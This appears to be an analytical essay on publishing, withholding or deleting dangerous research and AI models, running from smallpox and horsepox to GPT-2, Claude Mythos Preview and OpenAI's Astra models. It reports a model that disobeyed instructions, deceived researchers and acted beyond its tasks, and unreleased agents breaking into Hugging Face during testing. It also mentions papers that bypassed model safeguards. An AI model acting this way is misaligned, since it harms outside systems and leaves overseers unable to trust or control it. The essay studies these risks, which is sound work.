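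In 2011 the United States and Russia led the campaign to keep the virus, while Iran led a group of countries that wanted it destroyed. After two days of argument the Assembly put off destruction for three years and rejected an American proposal to put it off for five, according to KFF, a health policy organisation. In 2024 the Assembly followed the unanimous advice of its expert committee and endorsed keeping the stocks, with another review due by 2029 (WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* gives the terms). WHO inspectors visited the American laboratory in April and May 2026.

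Those who wanted to destroy the official stocks of smallpox virus argued that this would remove the danger of the virus escaping. Their opponents answered that nobody could be sure these were the only stocks. In 2014, staff at the US National Institutes of Health found live smallpox virus in glass ampoules forgotten for more than 60 years. If a hostile government had secretly kept the virus, destroying the official stocks would leave everyone else with fewer ways to prepare for it.

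At first, both sides were arguing about a virus that nobody could make, but that gradually changed. Scientists published the smallpox virus's genetic sequence, and in 2002 others built a live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *Killing a Killer* described creating smallpox from scratch as readily achievable, even though nobody had yet built a poxvirus that way. In June 2015, a group advising WHO on synthetic biology concluded that the risk of smallpox returning had increased.

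A team at the University of Alberta built a live horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, and published the work in January 2018. The team wanted to test horsepox as a safer smallpox vaccine, and Tonix, an American drug company, paid part of the cost. Noyce and Evans, who carried out the project, defend it in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). They had informed WHO, obtained their institution's approval and a legal review, and asked four Canadian government agencies to evaluate the paper. They also say that the work requires advanced training, insider knowledge and equipment that few people have, and that talented scientists did not need their paper as a blueprint.

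Other scientists disagreed about how much the horsepox paper added. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, saw no major change in the likelihood of smallpox returning. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* argues that the paper reduced the uncertainties for anyone who wanted to make the virus. It quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised WHO, as saying that the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* judges that many molecular biologists could follow the method, which is hard to reconcile with Noyce and Evans's account of the skill required.

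These views conflict less if we separate knowing that smallpox can be made from knowing how to make it. WHO's advisers had accepted by 2015 that someone could make smallpox, so experts learned little from the horsepox work about whether it was possible. A team that wanted to try could still save time by reading how others had overcome practical problems. The case for publishing every detail therefore depends on the benefits, which Koblentz (2018) found unconvincing in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*. He considered the scientific basis for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker still. Noyce and Evans also point to possible benefits for research on cancer and malaria, but a less sensitive virus might have served that research just as well.

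Before the synthesis, destroying the stocks would have removed every known source of the virus and left only hidden or forgotten ones. Now a skilled laboratory might make a new source, so destruction can no longer ensure a permanent end to smallpox. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* concludes that destroying the stocks would be "pointless". That goes too far, because it would still prevent an accident or theft at the two laboratories that hold them.

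Synthesis also weakens one argument for keeping the virus. A government that destroyed its stock and later needed live virus to test a drug could have it made again, though slowly and only if the Assembly allowed it. The decision to keep or destroy the stocks therefore matters less than it did in 1996, and controlling who can obtain the DNA is more urgent.

### Esvelt's case for silence

Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, was less worried about what specialists learned from the horsepox paper than about what other people learned from news reports. Anyone familiar with synthetic biology already knew that much larger genomes could be assembled, but few other people would have connected synthetic yeast chromosomes with deadly viruses without the news reports about horsepox.

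Esvelt thinks even repeating public information can do harm. Each citation of a dangerous paper makes it slightly easier to find, and the total effect may be large although no single author feels responsible. In his own paragraph about hazardous material online, he left out the citations and said so. A single well-meaning scientist can release a dangerous detail, and nobody can take it back. He therefore wants authors, reviewers, editors and journalists to be habitually cautious.

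He does not want scientists to keep secrets from one another. His main complaint is that they hide their plans for fear that rivals will publish first, and so learn of the dangers only afterwards. He proposes that independent experts confidentially review certain experiments before they start, including any plan to build a virus that can infect mammals. For horsepox, the reviewers might have suggested building a virus of similar size with no deadly relative, or testing the vaccine and publishing the results without mentioning where the virus came from. The second suggestion seems hard to carry out, because horsepox was thought to be extinct and readers would have asked how the researchers got it.

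The main reply to Esvelt is that defenders also learn from what scientists publish. The mousepox paper prompted research on drugs, and the botulinum team's secrecy delayed the discovery that a treatment already existed. Lewis and colleagues add that secrecy makes accidents more likely because well-intentioned people do not know what to avoid. It may also lead people to hide worrying research.

The horsepox case supports this reply. The publicity that Esvelt criticised led the American government and the companies that make DNA to consider stronger checks on customers' orders, which was the reform he most wanted. A private warning might have reached the same officials and companies, since there were few of them, but whoever gave it would have had to persuade them to spend money on a danger that voters and most legislators had never heard of. Esvelt estimated that making screened DNA much cheaper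 than unscreened DNA would take about $500 million a year in subsidies.

Which side is right depends largely on who might misuse the result. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, there is little point in hiding what they could easily discover. If the attackers are numerous and unskilled, publicising even an obvious idea can be risky, because many of them would never have thought of it. Esvelt was mostly concerned with individuals and small groups, against whom silence is more useful. The studies of AI help for beginners suggest that such people may also now find it easier to look up whatever they have heard about.

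### A warning before anyone could build the thing

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and that few natural predators could digest it. Nobody had made one, and they thought nobody would be able to for at least ten years. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

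Esvelt and his colleagues had set a precedent for such early publicity when they described gene drive, a way of spreading engineered traits through wild populations, before it was in use. They did so only after experts had agreed that it would be slow, easy to detect and possible to reverse. The scientists who warned about mirror life had none of these reassurances and publicised a danger for which they saw no adequate defence.

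Publicity still made sense because a mirror bacterium would take well-funded specialists many years to make. Those specialists most needed to hear the warning, and almost no one else could act on the idea. A lone attacker who read the warning would gain nothing he could use. The greater risk is that a government might become interested, as Japan's did in biological weapons after the Geneva Protocol.

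The warning had some immediate effect. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. During 2025, scientists discussed possible limits at conferences in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. It was harder to decide where a ban should begin, because individual mirror molecules may make useful drugs and some of the same research would also help someone build a cell. The lack of a mirror bacterium in 2026 is no evidence that the warning worked, since the scientists who issued it did not expect one so soon. Better evidence would be laboratories abandoning projects they had already begun, as Adamala's did.

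Reviewers of the mousepox, H5N1 and horsepox work had to decide what to do with a finished proof of concept. "Confronting risks of mirror life" asked that nobody produce one. Defenders could still understand the danger, because the reasons for concern came from existing biology rather than from a demonstration.

### Giving some people access

Most viruses that biologists work on already exist, so never producing them isn't an option. Restricting access is an alternative to both publication and silence, and the oldest restrictions in this field apply to materials. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer if they find a match. Screening leaves the published science available but stops some people from using it. In 2018, according to Esvelt, screening was voluntary, and companies with about a fifth of the market did not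 belong to the consortium that practised it. Noyce and Evans thought the system worked well but warned that laboratories could increasingly make the DNA themselves.

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with colleagues from several other organisations, reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter the sequences of dangerous proteins enough for the screening programs to miss many of them. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. Before publishing, they told the programs' makers, who improved the software. The updated versions caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work.

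This followed the pattern of coordinated disclosure in software and succeeded for similar reasons. The defenders were a few known organisations that could update their programs within months. The paper described the weakness and the repair, while the sequences and some of the code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which decides who may see them. Researchers it approves can therefore check the result, which most people who read about the botulinum toxin in 2013 could not do. The updates have no effect on orders placed with companies that don't screen them.

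Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose restricting access to data as well, because AI models trained on biological data might one day help design more dangerous viruses. Two leading models whose developers had left out certain viral data performed worse on tests about viruses, and one improved after further training on some of the missing data. If a lack of data is what limits such models, controlling data could matter more than controlling computers or code, which are easy to obtain.

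The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is most of biology | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts, persist or avoid detection | Proof of identity, hardware keys and hidden marks that reveal the source of a leak |
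| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing system |
| 4 | What makes altered viruses more dangerous to people than natural ones | Screening of users in advance, with the closest monitoring |

At the two highest levels, researchers would send their programs to the data and take away only checked results. Health researchers in England and Wales already analyse patients' records this way, but they don't use it to train large AI models, which would need much more computing power. With such a system in 2012, the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers could have kept the mutations from the public and still let monitoring laboratories search for them.

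Bloomfield and colleagues also try to prevent the usual abuses of secrecy. They want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write specific rules, since scientists have struggled with vague ones. Researchers would get a decision by a guaranteed date and could appeal. The rules would apply to private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. They would lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

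The plan assumes that a model needs data about a dangerous trait to learn about that trait, which its designers admit is unproven. Some models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If future models can infer dangerous traits from harmless data, the levels will be set in the wrong places. The controls would also apply only to new data, because nobody can recall what is already public, so they would be most useful for expensive experiments that nobody has done yet. Bezuidenhout and Morrison describe an obstacle to controlling even that data. Research funders have spent years urging biologists to put as much data as possible online, often before publication, and the laboratories of the Human Genome Project agreed to release theirs within 24 hours. A scientist with new measurements of a dangerous virus may have promised one funder to share them widely and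 another to consider how they could be misused.

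## AI models withheld from release

Anyone who downloads a biological dataset can pass it on. AI companies have more control over their models, because customers can use a model while its weights stay on the company's computers. A company can keep a model to itself, give access to a few vetted users, or sell access to everyone.

In the best-known cases, companies withheld a model but announced what it could do. Rivals then knew such a model was possible but had to build their own. The time until somebody else produced a comparable model roughly measures how long the company delayed others by withholding it.

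### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, OpenAI was worried about misuse of the model, which could generate convincing fake news. Mint reports that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare. Some researchers considered withholding the model a wise precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

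In May OpenAI began a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions until it released the full model in November. By August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University had already released a model of the same size, built from OpenAI's published description with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's paper had given them most of the method, so OpenAI was withholding little more than the trained model itself. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not particularly useful because the work was "very easily replicable", though it might set a precedent.

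The feared wave of fake news never came, probably because GPT-2 wasn't much use to propagandists. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told the US Congress in June 2019 that people still had only limited control over what such models wrote. Someone who wants to spread a particular lie needs that control, and can write the lie by hand. OpenAI's caution can't explain the absence of fake news, because anyone could download a similar model from August 2019. Small-scale misuse may have gone unnoticed, since readers can't easily tell whether a machine wrote a text, but large-scale misuse would have been hard to miss.

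GPT-2 attracted imitators, as advocates of suppression would expect, but the imitators did no visible harm. Its case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a model that can do something criminals would pay for.

After GPT-2, the industry mostly stopped withholding models. Companies tested them, added safeguards and sold access, and Meta released its LLaMA models openly. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, seven years passed before another company delayed the general release of a major language model because it feared the effects on society.

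### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which Amodei now runs, announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that large software makers used to search their own code. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, unnoticed for 27 years, let an attacker remotely crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found it in a search of 1,000 runs that cost about $20,000 in total.

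The model was also much better than its predecessors at turning flaws into attacks. In a test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit less than 1% of the time, while Mythos Preview did so 72% of the time. Understanding AI points out that the test covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, so these exploits would not have let a website take over a user's computer. Most of the successes also relied on two flaws that Firefox's developers have since patched. Without them, Mythos Preview generally made only partial progress.

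Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Mythos Preview. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, worked directly with Anthropic in Project Glasswing, which aimed to repair flaws before the public, and therefore criminals, could use models of this kind. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It planned to develop safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering one like Mythos Preview more widely.

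Rivals learned from the announcement that a general-purpose language model could find and exploit such flaws, and roughly what a search cost. Specialists already had good reason to believe this. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that the AI-written security reports he received had been obviously poor until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". The announcement probably did more to persuade executives and officials, who decide how much to spend.

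There was some reason to doubt Anthropic's warning, because the company had built the model, run the tests, and stood to gain from a reputation for brilliance. Once the free credits ran out, it would also charge participants in Project Glasswing five times as much as for Opus. Mint nevertheless found the warning credible, partly because Google, a competitor, had joined the project. Mint also noted that the American government hoards flaws that others have not discovered, to use against adversaries, so the project's success could make many of America's cyber-weapons useless.

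According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. Mosk studied 13 organisations with access and found that they disclosed many more flaws without a matching rise in attacks, so the head start had some effect.

But finding a flaw protects users only after someone repairs it, and at the announcement 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Mosk measured about 470 extra disclosures a month. At that pace, disclosing the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's partners found in one month would take 21 months. This estimate is rough, because Anthropic had other partners and a maker may repair a flaw before disclosing it. Even at three times that pace, though, the work would take seven months, so four months could have been enough for the most dangerous flaws but probably not for the rest.

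### How soon others caught up

In May 2026, about a month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a network-attack test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.

OpenAI could not have copied Mythos Preview in a month. Developing a leading model takes much longer, so GPT-5.5 must have been well under way before April, and the two companies reached similar results separately. In terms of this report's earlier model, this is evidence of a crowded field and a high rediscovery rate, but not of how fast a rival could respond to the news.

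A similar score doesn't make two models interchangeable, because models with different strengths can do equally well on the particular tasks in a test. OpenAI also didn't acquire the weights of Mythos Preview or the list of flaws the model had found. Selling access to a model doesn't automatically give attackers its full abilities, because the maker can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts.

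Attackers have more to gain from a capable open-weight model, since nobody can switch off the copies. In July 2026 the Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the general gap at about 4 months. In November, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). His figures are upper limits, so they are compatible with the other two estimates.

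If the Institute's lag also applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would reach its April level between August and November 2026. The average wait in the earlier model's crowded field was two years, three to six times as long. The wait for AI is also less random than that model assumes, because rivals improve fairly steadily, so a company can reasonably estimate how long it has. It can plan to finish a defence that takes three months to build, but one that takes two years will almost certainly come too late.

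The lag could be longer than the scores suggest if developers of open-weight models tune them to well-known tests. It could be shorter for a skilled attacker, who can train a downloaded model further for a specific task.

### The Astra models

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of two thresholds in its safety rules. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it has either of two capabilities. The first is finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working exploits for them, with suitable tools but without human involvement. The second is planning and carrying out a new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The rules require safeguards during development and prohibit further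 development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the standard for this level.

OpenAI still released Astra that month, but it restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group and gave other customers a version with more protections. On 27 October, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra to paying ChatGPT users and to developers. Terra also meets the Critical threshold, and it came within eight weeks of OpenAI's first model at that level. It keeps Astra's protections and is cheap, at $1 per million tokens of input (a token is a chunk of text, often a short word).

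Customers who can send requests to Terra can also look for ways around its safeguards. Most participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues had little trouble getting around the safeguards of mid-2025 models, though current safeguards may be stronger. OpenAI is relying on Terra to refuse harmful requests, whereas Anthropic initially relied on denying most people access to Mythos Preview.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had disobeyed instructions during internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model did not do as well as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization".

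The danger came from the model's own behaviour, so concealing from rivals that such a model could be built would not have reduced it. OpenAI needed time to repair the model. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The following day OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which presents the decision as part of a general policy of holding back models that need more work to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this slows its releases. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Such a delay can be worthwhile even if a rival catches up in the meantime, provided the company uses the time to fix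 the fault.

### Models the companies keep for themselves

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a larger group of withheld models, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have models far more powerful than any they sell and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only or stop training new ones. Some thought researchers could solve the safety problems, but others were not convinced.

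The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the models. But in the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that such models exist. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. A model can do damage while it is still being tested, as unreleased OpenAI models did in July when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

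Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed what their unreleased models could do. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and that an OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Rivals can't use these models but know they exist. The Franck committee wanted to keep other countries unsure whether a bomb would work. AI companies have mostly given up that advantage, perhaps because impressive results attract customers, staff and investors.

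On 30 November Amodei announced further delays. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Delaying training comes closer than the other cases to not running the demonstration at all, although the delay is temporary.

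Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading companies are close together. Six weeks is more than a third of a four-month lead. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before using its newest models to develop more powerful ones, and Amodei wants a law that would extend the wait to between 60 and 90 days. Without such a wait, a company could keep a model from the public and still use it to build the next one faster.

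DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, published a policy on 3 December that could keep its future advanced models from public download. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) describes the policy's three levels of assessment, which cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek will assess downloads separately from online access. It will test models it is considering for download with its online service's protections turned off, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

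DeepSeek has not closed any particular model. If it applies the policy strictly, an open-weight lag of 4 to 7 months will no longer indicate how soon attackers can get the leading models' abilities from DeepSeek, though other developers could still publish their models. The requirements also become stricter as a model approaches the most advanced ones available, so a model that DeepSeek would withhold today might pass more easily once the leading models have improved. That makes sense if attackers could get the same ability elsewhere by then, but it gives little protection if every developer reasons this way.

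The other announcement came on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems now in use. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that technology companies supported the agency's call to upgrade. The warning gives attackers a hint that there is something to find, much as Ted Taylor's remark about a simple bomb gave Peter Zimmerman one. But encryption has too many users to warn them all privately, and few would pay for an upgrade without a reason.

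### Whether announcements draw in rivals

The clearest example of a rival following an announcement seems to be DeepSeek's R1. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published charts showing that o1 did better with more of this training and with more time on each problem, but hid the model's full reasoning and most details of the method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming, and published its weights and an account of how it was trained.

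OpenAI may have created an idea hazard by showing that trial-and-error training worked, which could have encouraged DeepSeek to spend more on it. But DeepSeek had described using this kind of training for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI later said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek benefited from access to a working product as well as any encouragement from the announcement.

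| Model and date of announcement | What rivals could see or use | First comparable model | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Results, most of the method, a small version | Gokaslan and Cohen's model, August 2019 | 6 months |
| o1, September 2024 | Results, an outline of the method, paid access to an early version | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Results and some examples of flaws | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on one test, May 2026 | 1 month |

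Rivals matched Mythos Preview soonest, although Anthropic had disclosed little about how it worked. This suggests that how long rivals take to match a model depends heavily on how far they had already got. But there are only three cases, each with a different standard for a match, so they don't show that disclosure makes no difference.

Timing can't prove that an announcement caused a rival's model. If the leaders are usually about four months ahead, a model comparable to o1 would have appeared about four months later even if OpenAI's announcement had no effect on DeepSeek. The interval is therefore hardly evidence either way. The usual lag also doesn't show how long rivals would take without announcements, because companies announce nearly all their leading models and the four months already reflect any encouragement this gives rivals.

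Better evidence would come from the rival company's internal records of when a project started, how its budget changed, and what its staff had tried before. Historians have such records for nuclear fission, where German physicists wrote to their government soon after Joliot's group published its measurements. The cause is also clear for GPT-2, because Gokaslan and Cohen said they set out to replicate it. No comparable public record shows what DeepSeek's managers decided in the weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

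A company can also gain financially by announcing that it is holding back. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay to training. One day's price can move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as bad news. They may have valued the caution, or they may have taken the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be, which would encourage rivals too.

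### What researchers publish about hacking agents

People who want to attack computers with AI can turn a model into an agent by adding software that lets it plan and carry out many steps. Academic researchers have published a lot of this software. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examines 54 papers that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Researchers usually build these agents to help security testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission.

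Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) acknowledged that someone could misuse the work. Only 8 (15%) reported a concrete measure to help prevent this, such as restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. By contrast, 91% described how the researchers had protected their own experiment, for example by running the agent on an isolated network.

Few of the 54 papers reported withholding anything for safety. The code for 21 agents (39%) was public, and another 6 papers (11%) printed prompts that an attacker could use. Four teams (7%) explicitly withheld their code or restricted access to it for security reasons. The remaining 23 papers did not mention whether the code was available. Some of those teams may have kept it private out of caution, so the true share may be higher than 7%.

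Of the papers that released code or prompts, 70% mentioned misuse, compared with 44% of those that did not. Researchers who publish an attack tool may feel more obliged to discuss its risks, or may expect reviewers to ask about them.

An agent's software can become more dangerous after publication without anyone changing it, because a user can connect it to a newer model. Only two of the papers included a warning that future models would make their work easier to abuse. A company that sells access to its model can watch for abuse and refuse the requests, though no company can do this for an open-weight model. But nine of the papers described getting around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the company.

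The harm from any one paper may still be small. Only one of the 54 papers reported new flaws, and the others mainly automated attacks that security specialists already knew. With 21 agents already public, a team that withholds another protects few people unless its agent is much better than the rest. The same would have been true if any one of the 21 teams had withheld its agent alone, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what the whole field should do.

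Major security conferences have begun to require papers to discuss ethics and can reject those that don't. Happe and Cito doubt that this will reduce misuse much, since researchers can satisfy most of the rules by describing who might be harmed. Happe and Cito would also require researchers to tell the company that makes the model about any safeguards they bypassed, and to explain how defenders can protect themselves.

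## Where the comparison with AI models holds and fails

A company that considers a model too dangerous to release can withhold it or delete its weights. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, included deletion as an option. If a model in training proved more dangerous than the company's safeguards allowed for, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether the danger "merits deletion" (Anthropic, 2023).

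### What deletion removes

To reproduce an AI model, a rival may need to know that such a model works, how to train it, or how to manage a very large training run. It also needs computing power, unless it can get the weights. Deletion removes only the weights:

| What a rival may need | After the developer deletes the weights | What could keep it from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the model works | Stays with everyone who has heard about the results | Silence from the start |
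| Training methods | Remain in code, notes and memories | Letting few people see them |
| Weights | Gone, if no copy survives | Deletion or good security |
| Staff skill | Stays with people who may change employer | Little, beyond persuading them to stay |
| Computing power | No effect | High prices and export controls |

The weights are still worth protecting because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training and can bypass the developer's safeguards. According to the 2023 policy, further training could almost certainly stop a model from refusing dangerous requests for less than 1% of the original training cost, or less than $10 million for a model that cost $1 billion. Deleting the weights, along with every backup and partly trained version, prevents this.

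A company that deletes a model but keeps its code, data and staff can train another. A rival with similar resources can also train one without stealing a copy.

### How quickly rebuilding gets cheaper

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper as methods improve. If a model costs $1 billion to train and the computing power needed to match it falls threefold each year, matching it will cost about $37 million after three years. If the computing power needed falls sixfold each year, the cost will be about $4.6 million.

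Both rates are plausible. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), researchers at Epoch AI and their co-authors estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Their 95% confidence interval ran from five to 14 months, and over three years that range makes an enormous difference:

| Yearly improvement | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 3 years | Time until it costs $10 million |
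|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | $552 million | $168 million | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | $333 million | $37 million | 4.2 years |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | $189 million | $7 million | 2.8 years |
| 6-fold | $167 million | $4.6 million | 2.6 years |

The sixfold rate is slightly above Epoch's range, but that range leaves out some improvements that developers make after the main training run. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used a rate of 2.8-fold a year for the methods Epoch measured and an informal guess of threefold for later improvements. Multiplied together, these would make training 8.4 times more efficient each year and cut the cost to $1.7 million after three years.

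Epoch's estimate comes from how well models built between 2012 and 2023 predicted ordinary text, so the cost of training a model to break into computers could fall at a different rate. It also leaves out changes in the price of chips, and the cost of staff and failed experiments. A rival benefits only from improvements it knows about, so if the leading companies stop publishing their methods, costs will fall more slowly for everyone else.

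At the threefold rate, a group with $10 million would have to wait about four years before it could train its own copy of a deleted model. But as long as open-weight models trail the leading models by only a few months, that lag, more than the cost of training, will limit how long deletion offers protection.

### Results that rivals can see coming

The Franck committee hoped that other countries would have to guess whether an atomic bomb worked. AI developers need to guess less about the next model, because models have improved fairly steadily as developers used more computing power and better methods. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that the two together had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. A rival can project this trend forward without seeing anyone's unreleased model.

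Developers also publish lists of the dangerous abilities they expect. In May 2025, eleven months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its list included discovering new "zero-day exploit chains", which are attacks that combine several unknown software flaws. A competitor could have read about this ability in Anthropic's policy before the announcement confirmed it.

The best reply is that trends predict general progress better than they predict when a particular ability will arrive. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that its techniques could not confidently predict how far a model was from a dangerous threshold, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation. Rivals can therefore learn from a demonstration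 that an ability has arrived and roughly what it costs. That information is valuable when the ability is a surprise, but much less so when every leading company is already testing for it.

Close competition also reduces what one company can achieve by holding back, and Anthropic has changed its policy in response. In 2023 Anthropic refused to accept competitors' equally dangerous models as an excuse, because doing so would encourage a "race to the bottom". By May 2025 the policy allowed the company to lower its requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, made this concern central, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

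This is a reasonable description of a crowded field, but every company in it could use the description to justify carrying on. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot show that the risk is under control. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that earlier versions contained a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready.

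Version 3.0 retains two conditional promises about the most capable models. Anthropic will delay them if necessary while it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all relevant competitors have good safety measures, it will also delay them until its own measures match. The second promise partly answers Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what the whole field should do. But it takes effect only if companies can verify one another's safety measures, which is difficult when they keep their work secret.

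### Useful and dangerous abilities in the same model

The General Advisory Committee could recommend giving up the hydrogen bomb without depriving hospitals or factories of anything they used. An AI model that finds software flaws, however, helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them. If Anthropic had deleted Mythos Preview, the software makers in Project Glasswing would have had to search their code with weaker tools.

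In its 2025 policy, Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement" in defences against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons if a model helped people with basic technical training to make them. It left the question open for cyberattacks, partly because defenders might use similar abilities. The case for suppression is therefore stronger for a model that mainly helps beginners make weapons than for one that finds flaws programmers can fix.

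Restricted access can preserve some of the benefit of a dangerous model. The 2023 policy gives the example of a model whose knowledge of biology is dangerous but also useful for cancer research. The company might offer such a model to a small group of vetted researchers. This works as long as the weights stay on the company's computers. Deleting the model would rule out this option, so deletion is a poor choice when trusted people could use the model to build a defence.

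### Harm from a model that nobody has released

Withholding a model does not protect outsiders from what it does during testing. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had not released the models behind these agents, and no criminal had stolen the agents.

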